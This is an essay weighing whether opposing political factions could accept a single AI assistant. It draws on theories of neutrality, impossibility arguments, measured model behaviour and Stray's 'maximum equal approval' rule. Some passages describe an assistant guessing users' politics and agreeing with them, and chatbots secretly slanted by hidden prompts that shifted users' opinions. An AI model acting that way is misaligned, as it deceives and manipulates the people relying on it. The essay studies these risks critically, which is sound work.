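# Can one AI assistant be acceptable to opposing political factions?

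## What it means for opposing factions to accept one assistant

People of every political persuasion use the same few AI assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, to answer questions and write text, and some of their requests are political. A faction is a group of people who take the same side on a contested issue, whether or not they belong to the same party. A faction accepts an assistant when its members judge it fair enough to use and trust. Whether deeply opposed factions could all accept the same assistant is a question partly about people and partly about mathematics, because some writers think theorems about voting or fairness rule it out.

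Suppose someone asks an assistant whether abortion should be legal. It might say yes, because the decision belongs to the woman, and mention the opposing view only as a religious objection. It might decline to discuss the subject. Or it might give a balanced answer, which presents each side's case at similar length and takes no side. Such an answer would set out the case for legal abortion (a woman's authority over her own body, the dangers of illegal procedures) and the case against (the fetus is a human life that the law should protect), and mention positions in between, such as limits by stage of pregnancy. Most people would probably call the balanced answer neutral, but the refusal could also count as neutral under some meanings of the word.

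### Kinds of neutrality

Political philosophers worked out these meanings for governments. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten reduces policy-making to three parts: the state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the policy's expected effects. Neutrality can apply to any of the three.

Neutrality of intent requires that policy-makers neither aim to help one way of life nor rely on a judgement that it is better than its rivals. Patten thinks this standard is too permissive. Legislators might give one church official status because they expect the link to make the state look more legitimate, with no view on whether the church's teachings are true. Their policy would plainly not be neutral, even though their intention was. A developer could do much the same with an assistant. If its lawyers worry about requests for essays in favour of banning abortion, the company might train the assistant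 to refuse them while it still writes essays for the other side. The assistant would then be biased towards legal abortion, even if nobody at the company favoured it.

Neutrality of treatment requires the state's policies to help or hinder rival ways of life equally. Taxing the goods one group uses at 15% and the goods its rivals use at 25% fails this test, whatever the motive and even if the difference changes nobody's habits. Patten also imagines a public field that any group may book for the sport of its choice. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to use it, but too few people want to play cricket to make up a match, so in practice the rule helps only softball. For an assistant, equal treatment means being even-handed, which is to treat opposing requests or viewpoints equally well, whatever either side then thinks of it.

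The cricketers' complaint is about neutrality of effect, which requires that a policy leave no way of life more or less successful than its rivals, measured from some baseline, unless another policy makes up the difference. Almost no policy meets this standard. Patten points out that even ordinary civil liberties fail, since dull or unpopular ways of life do worse once people are free to leave them. The philosopher John Rawls gave up on this kind of neutrality, as *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, on the ground that educational institutions tilt the social climate whatever anyone does. The balanced abortion answer isn't neutral in effect either, because a reader who has only ever heard one side's arguments will probably move in one direction, if she moves at all, when she meets the other's. Nor is refusing to answer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in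 AI Is Impossible*, argue that inaction implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger.

An answer can treat both sides equally and still be false, for example by repeating each side's favourite false statistic about the risks of abortion. If only one side's statistic is false, an honest answer corrects only that side. Whether this breaks neutrality of treatment depends on whether one judges by the standard of evidence, which was the same for everyone, or by the corrections, which went to only one faction. The first test seems better to people on neither side, but the corrected faction has no particular reason to prefer it.

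Acceptance depends on people's judgements, and it neither requires nor follows from neutrality or truthfulness. An assistant could win acceptance dishonestly by guessing each user's politics and agreeing. Both factions might be delighted with it, but it would be neither neutral nor truthful, and it would not usefully count as a single assistant because it would tell each faction something different. This is a real risk, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. A scrupulously balanced answer can still be unacceptable to everyone. Giving both sides of the abortion debate comparable space may offend both people who regard abortion as killing and people who regard it as a basic right.

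### Three levels of acceptance

People can accept or reject a single answer, such as the balanced one on abortion. They can also judge an assistant's answers across many issues, which can reveal a slant, meaning a systematic tilt towards one faction, that no single answer shows. For example, an assistant that declines to write a joke about one party's leader looks cautious until someone learns that it wrote one about the other party's leader. Fisher and colleagues warn that such one-sided refusals can bias a whole system.

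Finding such patterns takes many matched requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, far more than any ordinary user sees. Users judge from their own conversations and from what they hear about other people's, so they may miss a real slant or infer one from a single bad reply. Someone who dislikes the assistant's answer on abortion might still accept the assistant because it was fair on guns and taxes.

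Factions also judge the assistant as a branded product with a company behind it. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, in the same year that the US government began writing neutrality into its terms for buying AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. People can come to believe an accusation like Sacks's without ever using Claude, and a better answer on abortion does little to address it. The company's reputation may well also affect how people read individual answers, so that someone who thinks the assistant belongs to the other side judges the same balanced answer less charitably.

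### How a model gets its political behaviour

A model's default politics, meaning how it handles political questions without special instructions, develop in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with something of how often and how well the text's writers argued for different views.

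Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes next. Human raters compare answers and choose the better one. The developer uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. If most raters find one kind of answer about abortion more reasonable, that kind will tend to score higher, even if nobody intended it.

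Developers also write down the behaviour they want, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for the model. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses. In a step called character training, Anthropic rewards answers that come closer to a written list of traits. One trait is to inform or discuss different perspectives, without taking sides, on topics that include abortion rights.

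The system prompt comes last. It contains instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) confirms that the prompts on Anthropic's own site include explicit instructions on political neutrality. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own prompts, and the constitution lets them turn balance off, for example in an app for debate practice. OpenAI likewise treats objectivity as a default that a user can override by explicit instruction, though it pledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Opposing factions therefore share a set of defaults that businesses or users can change.

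Models don't always follow their developers' written principles. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% adherence to Anthropic's principles. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% adherence to OpenAI's, and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are old now, but the reasons OpenAI gives for such gaps may still apply to newer ones. No training process covers every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then fail in a new situation.

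### Developers' stated aims

Anthropic has come close to making acceptance itself the goal. Its 2025 post on political bias says the company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. The constitution, published two months later, adds an important word, saying that Claude should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy". An assistant that fooled both sides would meet the earlier wording but not the later one. In it, Askell and colleagues also require factual accuracy, including on politically sensitive topics, and concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions. Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, they adopt a standard of acceptance, aiming for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

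OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the sentence "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and the company's reason is that the product works only if people trust it to be objective. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) restates the aim as keeping responses "politically neutral". To measure bias, the company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each, and had a model grade the replies for five faults:

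- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- voicing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a valid reason

All five are faults in the text of an answer. Anthropic's test, which compares replies to opposing requests, also evaluates text and relies mainly on a model as grader. Both companies report good scores, but neither test has Democrats and Republicans judge whether the answers are fair. Even-handedness may be a decent stand-in for acceptance, but these tests can't show whether it is.

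### An experiment with slanted chatbots

An assistant's political slant would matter less if it did not influence users. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. They recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans online and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, with hidden text added before each message to create the slant. The researchers did not tell participants that a chatbot might be biased.

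In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, talked to a chatbot, and gave their opinions again. On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, Democrats who used a liberal or conservative chatbot moved toward its position, compared with Democrats who used a neutral one. The liberal chatbot moved Republicans away from the conservative position, but the conservative one had no measurable effect on them, probably because they already agreed with it. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot lowered support in both parties, while the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one, partly because even the neutral chatbot had moved both parties in a liberal direction.

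In the other task, participants played a city mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by 5.7% on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5%. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0% and cut public safety by 6.6%.

Only 54% of the people who had a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected people from being swayed, although the sample was small for that comparison. So a faction has some reason to care about slant even if its members are confident they can spot it. The result also suggests that acceptance doesn't prove fairness, because people can be content with an assistant that is shifting their opinions. It is less clear how far the effect extends, because conversations averaged five exchanges,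 the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and few people have firm views on the topics discussed. The shifts would probably be smaller on abortion, where more people have firm views.

### Impossibility theorems

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing can meet every condition on a list at once. Each condition usually looks reasonable on its own.

Two kinds of neutrality can conflict. One is to treat both sides of the abortion question equally well, and the other is to leave the number of readers on each side unchanged. If one side's case converts more opponents than the other's under equal treatment, no assistant can be neutral in both ways, because that side will end up with more readers than it started with.

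The proof is trivial, but harder ones can be read the same way. No engineering can get around a valid theorem, but we can ask whether its premises hold in the case at hand. If some audience finds the two cases equally persuasive, *a* equals *b* and the contradiction disappears. If nobody wanted neutrality of effect in the first place, and Patten, for one, does not think liberals owe it, then the theorem rules out something no one was trying to build. The three conditions also don't include acceptance. A faction could lose a few readers to an answer and still judge it fair, so the theorem doesn't settle whether both factions could accept the assistant. The theorems people cite against a shared assistant have much deeper proofs, but they apply to an assistant only if their premises, which concern voting rules and measures of fairness, are true of it.

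## The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, meaning that a system favours no political viewpoint over another, and they argue that no AI system can achieve it. They support this claim with a set of premises rather than a formal proof. Some premises are about politics in general and others are about how developers build models. They are largely independent, so a critic who refutes one still has to answer the rest.

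### Premises about politics

People judge neutrality by their own views, so an answer that looks neutral to one faction can look biased to another. A balanced answer on abortion, for example, needs a word for what an abortion ends. "Fetus" is the ordinary medical term, but some opponents of abortion think people use it to avoid the moral question. Many supporters of abortion rights think people who say "unborn child" have decided that question in advance.

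Neutrality also rests on values. An answer that sets out both cases reflects the belief that readers should hear both and make up their own minds, which is a commitment to tolerance that some people reject. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who held that anyone who argues for neutral politics already takes a side, because theocrats and Stalinists have rival ideas of what politics should be.

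Patten agrees that neutrality rests on particular values but doesn't think this makes it incoherent. He imagines the United States staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also neutral. The American reason isn't neutral, but the United States still takes neither side. Similarly, a developer committed to tolerance can still treat the two sides of the abortion debate alike. If neutrality always rests on particular values, it can't stand above all values, but most people don't ask that of a chatbot.

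Moderate views aren't neutral either, because they are political views too. An assistant that recommended allowing abortion up to 15 weeks would be taking a position that committed people on both sides reject. In Iwasa's numerical example of the problem, two people want different amounts of some good, one −4 and the other 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five away from each. Then a third person arrives who wants exactly 1. Supplying 1 now favours her, and no other number is equally far from all three. In a whole population, the chance that such a number exists is almost zero. The state could come close to neutrality by supplying 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what the three people want, but nobody wants 1,000. Refusing to discuss abortion is a little like this, since it treats everyone about equally by giving nobody what they want.

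Iwasa's proof depends on putting everyone on a single line. If positions differ in two respects, there is usually a point equally distant from any three people, the centre of the circle that passes through their positions. An answer about abortion can vary in many respects, so a handful of factions might well have such a point, although a population of millions would not. Equal distance is also a strange requirement, since the first two people might both be content with 1 even though the third is happier with it.

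### Silence and the stronger side

Fisher and colleagues object that inaction helps the stronger side, which is easiest to see where one faction dominates. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss abortion with anyone. In a town where almost everybody opposes abortion, a teenager who asks about it won't get the other side's arguments from the assistant, so the local majority keeps its advantage. The same refusal helps supporters of legal abortion in a town where almost everybody agrees with them.

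The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed this kind of case in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using an example from Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win if the father stays out of it or helps both equally. On Raz's view, as Iwasa explains it, the father who stays out is neutral but unfair to the younger child. So the weaker side in a political dispute can concede that an assistant's silence is neutral and still object that it is unfair. This objection may make the assistant less acceptable than the objection that silence isn't neutral.

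Raz also considered Uruguay, which had no relations with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both countries that only one of them lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, Uruguay had to start supplying one side in a war to be neutral, the opposite of what people ordinarily mean by the word. Raz concluded that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline we compare it with, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. The assistant's refusal to discuss abortion changes nothing compared with a world in which the assistant doesn't exist, but it denies the weaker side the hearing that a full answer would have given it.

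The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations determine the baseline. Uruguay hinders neither country if neither was counting on its help. By that standard, an assistant's refusal probably does hinder people, since they expect an assistant that answers almost everything else to answer this too. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. That seems true of chatbots, since some people treat them as a reference book and others as an adviser.

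### Whether anyone could check

Fisher and colleagues argue that even if an assistant were neutral, nobody could establish that it was, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and no one can fully know another person's intentions. They take this from Merrill and Weinstock's essay collection *Political Neutrality* (2014). A developer could publish every instruction it gives its model about abortion, and a suspicious reader could still wonder why it chose those instructions.

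This premise is weaker than the others. Neutrality can be possible even if it's hard to check, just as a fair coin is still fair when it lands in the dark. Researchers can also estimate effects, at least roughly, with experiments like the one on slanted chatbots. The premise covers only intentions and consequences, not neutrality of treatment, which anyone can partly check with matched requests like Anthropic's.

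Some philosophers are also less pessimistic about the kinds of neutrality the premise does cover. *Consequential Neutrality Revivified* (Clarke, 2014), in the same collection, defends a form of neutrality of consequences. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification, which concerns only the reasons given for a principle, may be possible for someone who accepts that this neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. A developer could be neutral in this sense by defending the balanced abortion answer on the ground that reasonable people disagree.

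### Premises about models

The remaining premises concern engineering. Pretraining text and human raters may both favour one side, usually by accident but sometimes by design. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by seven of the same researchers, adds the many decisions developers make about which data to use and how the system should respond. Models' replies are also partly random. Suppose an assistant leans towards legal abortion in one reply out of a hundred and against it equally often. It is neutral on average, but if a million people ask, about 10,000 will get a reply that leans one way and about 10,000 a reply that leans the other, and any of them can post a screenshot.

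These are good reasons to expect some slant in every model, but they don't show that the slant must be large or that it can't keep shrinking. Fisher and colleagues describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research challenge, which is a more modest claim than their title makes.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues argue that perfect neutrality is impossible, but they borrow Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose that developers approximate it. Neutrality leaves people free to make their own decisions, and it suits questions on which nobody can be sure which view is best.

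Iwasa, by contrast, reads Raz as arguing that we can't even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two readings may be compatible. Once someone has chosen a baseline, one answer can be more neutral than another. If the baseline is equal space, an answer with 300 words for each side of the abortion debate is closer to neutral than one with 500 words for one side and 100 for the other. Someone who thinks space should follow the strength of the arguments might rank them the other way round. Raz's point is that reason doesn't determine which baseline to use. A developer can therefore move towards neutrality relative to a baseline, but it has to choose the baseline, and a faction can dispute that choice.

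### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues describe eight approximations of neutrality, which rest on quite different ideas of what neutrality is. Four apply to a single answer. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. The assistant can refuse to answer, and developers know how to train it to do so because they already train models to decline dangerous requests. A refusal is easy to understand, but the user learns nothing from it, and it can do harm if the model also refuses to tell her what the law allows her to do. Avoidance is a gentler approach in which the assistant offers something related, such as the fact that an abortion ends a pregnancy. Developers could use a filter to send political questions to a model trained to reply this way. Such a reply may confuse or annoy the user, and it can still be slanted. For example, if the assistant mentions the current legal limit,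 it may seem to endorse that limit.

Reasonable pluralism presents every reasonable view in one answer, as the balanced abortion answer does. It is close to what other researchers call Overton pluralism. Developers can train a model on contributions from people across the political spectrum, or combine the outputs of several models with different leanings. The main drawback is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable. For abortion, they would have to decide whether to include the view that it is murder and the law should punish it as such, or the view that it should be legal until birth for any reason. Rawls, who originated the idea, left "reasonable" vague on purpose. Such answers also get long, and giving views equal space can make a poorly supported claim about medical risks look as credible as a sound one.

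The assistant can also take a side and say so, which Fisher and colleagues call output transparency. It might argue for legal abortion and add that the argument reflects a liberal view. Either the model or a separate system checks the answer for bias. But a label leaves the persuasive content in place, and in the chatbot experiment described earlier, recognising a slant did not clearly protect people from it.

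Three more approximations of neutrality apply to the assistant as a whole. Under uniform neutrality, the assistant gives users in Texas and California the same answer on abortion, and handles comparable topics alike. Developers can train for this by penalising answers that vary with who is asking. Uniformity sacrifices personalisation and doesn't remove slant on its own, because an assistant that argued for legal abortion to everybody would still be uniform. Under reflective neutrality, the assistant instead matches each user's politics, through a small set of adjustable parameters or a personal system prompt. This gives users what they want but reinforces what they already think.

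With system transparency, the developer documents the assistant's leanings and where they came from. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels, that would show how the assistant leans on economic and social issues in a given country and language. A user could then read its answer about abortion with its social leaning in mind, though the leaning would remain. Someone would also have to decide what the label measures. If governments decided, a ruling party could require it to show how strongly the assistant supports the current leader.

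The last approximation applies to the whole market. If many assistants with different leanings compete, a user can consult one that opposes abortion and one that supports it, or simply pick the one she likes. Some writers prefer such a market to any single neutral assistant. Its main drawbacks are confusion from contradictory answers and the risk that unsafe systems spread. Fisher and colleagues measure success by the variance of the assistants' answers, which is an odd choice because variance measures spread, not balance, so a market of mildly liberal and extremely liberal assistants could pass.

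Fisher and colleagues also rate the eight techniques for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. The researchers use fairness, the impartial treatment of all viewpoints, to judge how near a model comes to true neutrality, yet output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency all fail on it. By that measure, these three are ways of accepting a slant, and it's a stretch to call them approximations of neutrality.

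### How models answered

Fisher and colleagues tested ten models to find out which of the four answer-level approximations they use. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. The researchers used a flowchart to decide which kind of reply each question should get. A question like the one about abortion asks for an opinion, doesn't require a particular viewpoint, and has a few well-known sides, so the flowchart leads to reasonable pluralism. For "Should we have slavery?" it leads to a direct answer.

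On 150 political questions that called for pluralism, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so only 69% of the time and implicitly took a side in 21% of its replies. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample, with 75% agreement.

The Stanford brief concludes that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, are more politically biased overall. The results for R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which took sides in 8% of replies, fit that conclusion. But GPT-4o mini, a closed model, took sides in 6%, more often than the open models OLMo 2 (2%) and Qwen 2.5 (3%).

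The models disagreed more about universal rights. The researchers wrote 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights and held that an assistant should simply answer questions about them. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time, while Claude did so only 8% of the time and usually offered several viewpoints. Whether Claude was too cautious depends on whether one regards these rights as settled. Some factions would say that parts of the declaration aren't, since it includes rights to asylum and social security. Neither the flowchart nor an assistant can be neutral about which questions are open.

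### Acceptance without neutrality

People plainly accept things that are not perfectly neutral, so this argument does not show that opposing factions can't share an assistant. Denmark and Norway could both be content with American neutrality while knowing that it was for Sweden's sake. A divorcing couple can accept a mediator who has opinions about marriage. An assistant could write "unborn child" when it gives the case against abortion and "fetus" when it gives the case for legal abortion. Both factions might accept the answer, whether or not it was strictly neutral, because each found its own case in its own words.

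Some of the premises give factions reasons to withhold acceptance. The weaker side can fairly complain when an assistant stays silent. People who already distrust a company will assume the worst about intentions they can't check, and random variation in the assistant's answers will keep giving them bad examples. Anyone who rejects tolerance outright and thinks the other side of the abortion debate deserves no hearing will reject every answer that gives it one. It would take surveys, not philosophical argument, to find out how many people feel that way.

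The premise that comes closest to ruling out an assistant acceptable to both factions is that people judge neutrality from their own political position. If every answer that one faction found fair seemed biased to the other, no assistant could be acceptable to both. Fisher and colleagues don't make a claim that strong, and researchers can test it by showing both factions the same answers. People may also accept an answer they don't find perfectly fair. One proposal is therefore to look for the answer that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, wherever it falls on the political spectrum.

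## The case for answers that both sides approve of equally

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that an assistant should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided the same percentage of each side says so. He calls this standard of neutrality maximum equal approval. People can approve of an answer they would never have written themselves. For abortion, researchers would show several answers to people on both sides and ask them whether each answer fairly represents their view alongside others.

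Stray arrived at this rule after rejecting two alternatives. The first, a version of neutrality of effect, was to train an assistant to leave people's political opinions unchanged. Such training would penalise every change of mind, even one made for good reasons, so the assistant would learn to hide the facts most likely to persuade people. The second was objectivity, which is too weak because a writer can slant an answer by choosing which true statements to include. Under Stray's rule, an answer may persuade people as long as both sides think the presentation was fair.

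*Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a mid-2025 research proposal, made equal approval from both sides part of a plan for models that tell the truth, don't manipulate politics and have the trust of opposing sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then gave the idea a mathematical form and mainly asked raters whether they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Approval seems a harder test than fair inclusion, since someone can accept that her view is in the answer and still disapprove because the other side's is there too. The study also asked about inclusion and fairness, and all the ratings correlated strongly.

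### How the rule picks an answer

Each rater chooses a point on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A faction's approval score is its average, written *s*₁ for supporters of legal abortion and *s*₂ for opponents. The definition also allows *s*₁ and *s*₂ to be the percentage of each side that approves, which can give a different result. For example, a faction averages 0.7 if 70% strongly approve and 30% strongly disapprove. It also averages 0.7 if 80% mildly approve and the rest have no opinion, though nobody disapproves.

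The rule first discards any answer if another answer scores higher with one faction and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. For example, the rule discards a refusal that scores 0.4 with both factions if a balanced answer scores 0.6 with one and 0.5 with the other. Without this step, gibberish that everyone rated 0 would count as perfectly neutral.

For a question *x*, the rule selects the frontier answer *y* that minimises *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*)), where *f* measures imbalance. Stray and colleagues mostly use the difference, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. They also consider the log ratio, |log(*s*₁/*s*₂)|, and −min(*s*₁, *s*₂), which is smallest when the less satisfied faction is as satisfied as possible. If the frontier contains an answer with *s*₁ = *s*₂, all three measures select it.

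### Why an equal point should exist

On a graph with *s*₁ along the bottom and *s*₂ up the side, the frontier slopes downwards, because any move along it that pleases one faction more must please the other less. The line of equal approval slopes upwards from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Answers that favour opponents of abortion lie above that line and answers that favour supporters lie below it. If the frontier starts above the line, ends below it and has no gaps, it must cross the line. It can't cross twice, because the frontier falls as the line rises.

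The same argument can be made in algebra by writing the frontier as a function, *s*₂ = *g*(*s*₁). The difference *g*(*s*₁) − *s*₁ is positive at one end of the frontier and negative at the other. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere, and because it is strictly decreasing, it equals zero only once. The pair of scores is therefore unique, but the text may not be, since two quite different texts about abortion could both score (0.7, 0.7).

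The strict decrease ensures that the frontier meets the line at most once, and it follows from the definition of the frontier. Continuity, which keeps the frontier from jumping over the line, is an empirical guess. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be nearly continuous because a writer can vary a text in endless small ways, each of which shifts approval slightly. That is plausible for changes in length and emphasis but less so for certain words. Calling abortion killing, for example, is a yes-or-no choice that may change approval abruptly.

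Where there is a gap, the choice of *f* matters. Suppose only two answers are on the frontier, one scoring (0.9, 0.5) and the other (0.3, 0.6). The difference is smaller for the second answer, so the difference rule selects it, even though its score is 0.6 lower among supporters of legal abortion and only 0.1 higher among opponents. The other two measures select the first answer. Stray and colleagues found that the three measures gave similar results on their own data, but raising the lower score looks like the safest choice in general.

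The remaining assumption is that some answers favour each side, so that the two ends of the frontier fall on opposite sides of the line of equal approval. These answers have to be on the frontier themselves, since a bad answer can favour one faction wherever the frontier lies. The assumption is usually safe, because the answer a faction likes best is on the frontier (ties aside), and the other faction will rarely like that answer even more. But suppose opponents of abortion distrust AI so much that the best score they give any answer is 0.4, for an essay arguing their own case, while supporters give the same essay 0.5 because it is well written. Then every answer on the frontier scores higher with supporters, and there is no point of equal approval. The essay against abortion has the smallest gap between the two scores, so the rule would have the assistant give that essay to everybody.

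### Equal approval without acceptance

In two invented questions, each faction gives 0.9 to an answer that takes its own side. The first question is whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Each faction is fairly tolerant of the other side's answer and gives it 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1.4 everywhere along the frontier. The factions therefore approve equally when both give 0.7, which is close to "agree" on the rating scale. That is 0.2 less than each would give if the assistant took its side.

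The second question is whether abortion should be legal. Each faction gives the other side's answer only 0.1, and the two scores multiply to 0.09 along the frontier. They are equal at 0.3 each, barely above "disagree". This answer meets the definition of maximum equal approval as well as the answer about the driving charge does, but both factions disapprove of it.

Stray suggested that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. He considers it an advantage that his rule still identifies a fair answer when approval is low. That is reasonable for a definition of neutrality, but acceptance also requires a minimum level of approval. A natural minimum is 0.5, where the average rater neither approves nor disapproves, though a developer might well aim higher.

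With a minimum in place, the equal answer shows whether any answer can be acceptable to both factions. If it scores 0.3 with both, no other answer can score above 0.3 with both, because then the equal answer would not be on the frontier. So if the equal answer falls short of the minimum, every other answer falls short with at least one faction. The second example may be uncommon in practice, since in Stray and colleagues' survey of Americans, each of the 20 issues had an answer that scored above 0.6 with both sides.

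Requiring equal approval can also lower the average score. If the two factions in the abortion example are the same size, a one-sided answer averages 0.5 across the population, while the equal one averages 0.3. With a separate assistant for each side, the score would be 0.9 on both sides.

### Three or more factions

Many people want abortion to be legal only up to some stage of pregnancy, and they may not feel that either side speaks for them. If they count as a third faction, there are three scores, the frontier is usually a surface, and equal approval requires *s*₁ = *s*₂ = *s*₃. The frontier still has at most one such point, because if there were two, every faction would prefer the one with the higher score. But the crossing argument no longer guarantees that one exists.

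Suppose the best compromise scores 0.5 with each of the two committed factions and 0.8 with the moderates, who are easier to please. The only way to make the scores equal may be to write an answer that moderates like less and nobody likes more, which would not be on the frontier. The measures of imbalance can then rank answers differently. Another frontier answer that scores 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7 has a smaller gap between its highest and lowest scores, but the compromise has a higher minimum. As Stray and colleagues say, their framework extends to more than two sides with a suitable choice of *f*, but that choice matters more than it does with two.

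Someone also has to decide which factions to count. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps ones that matter to many people, and he thinks it practical to consider only three to five groups. Stray and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from the theory of proportional representation. The developer surveys *n* people and chooses how many positions, *k*, to recognise. An algorithm then groups people with similar opinions and selects *k* positions to represent them, so that any sufficiently like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people is guaranteed representation.

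For example, suppose that out of 1,000 people, 400 want abortion to be legal throughout pregnancy, 300 want it legal up to a limit, 200 want a ban with exceptions and 100 want a total ban. With four positions, a group needs 250 people, so the two larger groups qualify. The two groups that want a ban are too small on their own but qualify together if the algorithm treats their opinions as close enough. With ten positions, the 100 people who want a total ban would qualify by themselves.

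This method avoids one difficulty with reasonable pluralism, because a position counts when enough people hold it and nobody has to judge whether it is reasonable. But the developer still chooses *k* and how to measure distance between opinions, and those choices determine whether the people who want a total ban are represented separately. A group just over the threshold also counts as much as the largest faction, while a slightly smaller one counts for nothing, even if the policy affects its members more than anyone else. This could exclude transgender athletes from a policy about them, since they are a tiny share of the people with opinions on the issue.

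The choice of population matters too. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger (2015) points out that an article on gun policy that seems even-handed to Americans can look extremely biased to a British reader, who finds the very idea of gun rights strange. Stray mentions research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. He thinks all users should get the same answer, but surveys in Armenia, Azerbaijan and the rest of the world would probably produce three different ones. He also suggests giving the best arguments for a flat earth to a user who believes in it, though perhaps not to anyone else, which may be polite but makes the answer depend on who is asking.

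### Mill, Rawls and mediators

Stray and colleagues defend their definition partly by citing John Stuart Mill, who held that we should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". This supports an answer that puts both cases well, but it doesn't by itself support equal approval, because one side may still like such an answer less than the other does. Committed partisans tend to see balanced coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect), so strengthening one side's case will probably lower the other side's approval. Stray and colleagues hope the pressures will balance, since people should object to weak arguments for their own side and to misleading ones for the other. But people might also be happy to see a feeble version of their opponents' case, and it is unclear whether they approve more of answers that are true.

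John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate she would be on would have no reason to favour either. She would reject a rule that names a favoured side, but equal approval isn't the only alternative. Suppose 90% of people support legal abortion, and she must choose between an answer that both sides approve of at 0.7 and one that supporters approve of at 0.9 and opponents at 0.5. Her expected approval is 0.7 with the first and 0.86 with the second, so she might prefer a rule that counts each person equally over one that counts each faction equally. Rawls thought people in that position would guard against the worst outcome, which favours the first answer. That caution makes sense for a society's basic institutions, which were his subject, but perhaps less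 sense for a chatbot's answers.

Mediation provides a more practical argument. Stray quotes a mediator who prefers "multi-partial" to "impartial" because it means favouring everyone equally rather than no one. The mediator has to make sure that both parties can trust the process, but doesn't have to think both are right. Stray and colleagues likewise argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep all sides using and trusting the same source of information. They consider it an essential public good to have some AI models that people trust across political lines, though they don't want every model to be neutral.

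This seems to me the best of the arguments.

The comparison to mediation supports the goal of trust more directly than the goal of equal approval. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator with close ties to one party can sometimes be effective.

### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

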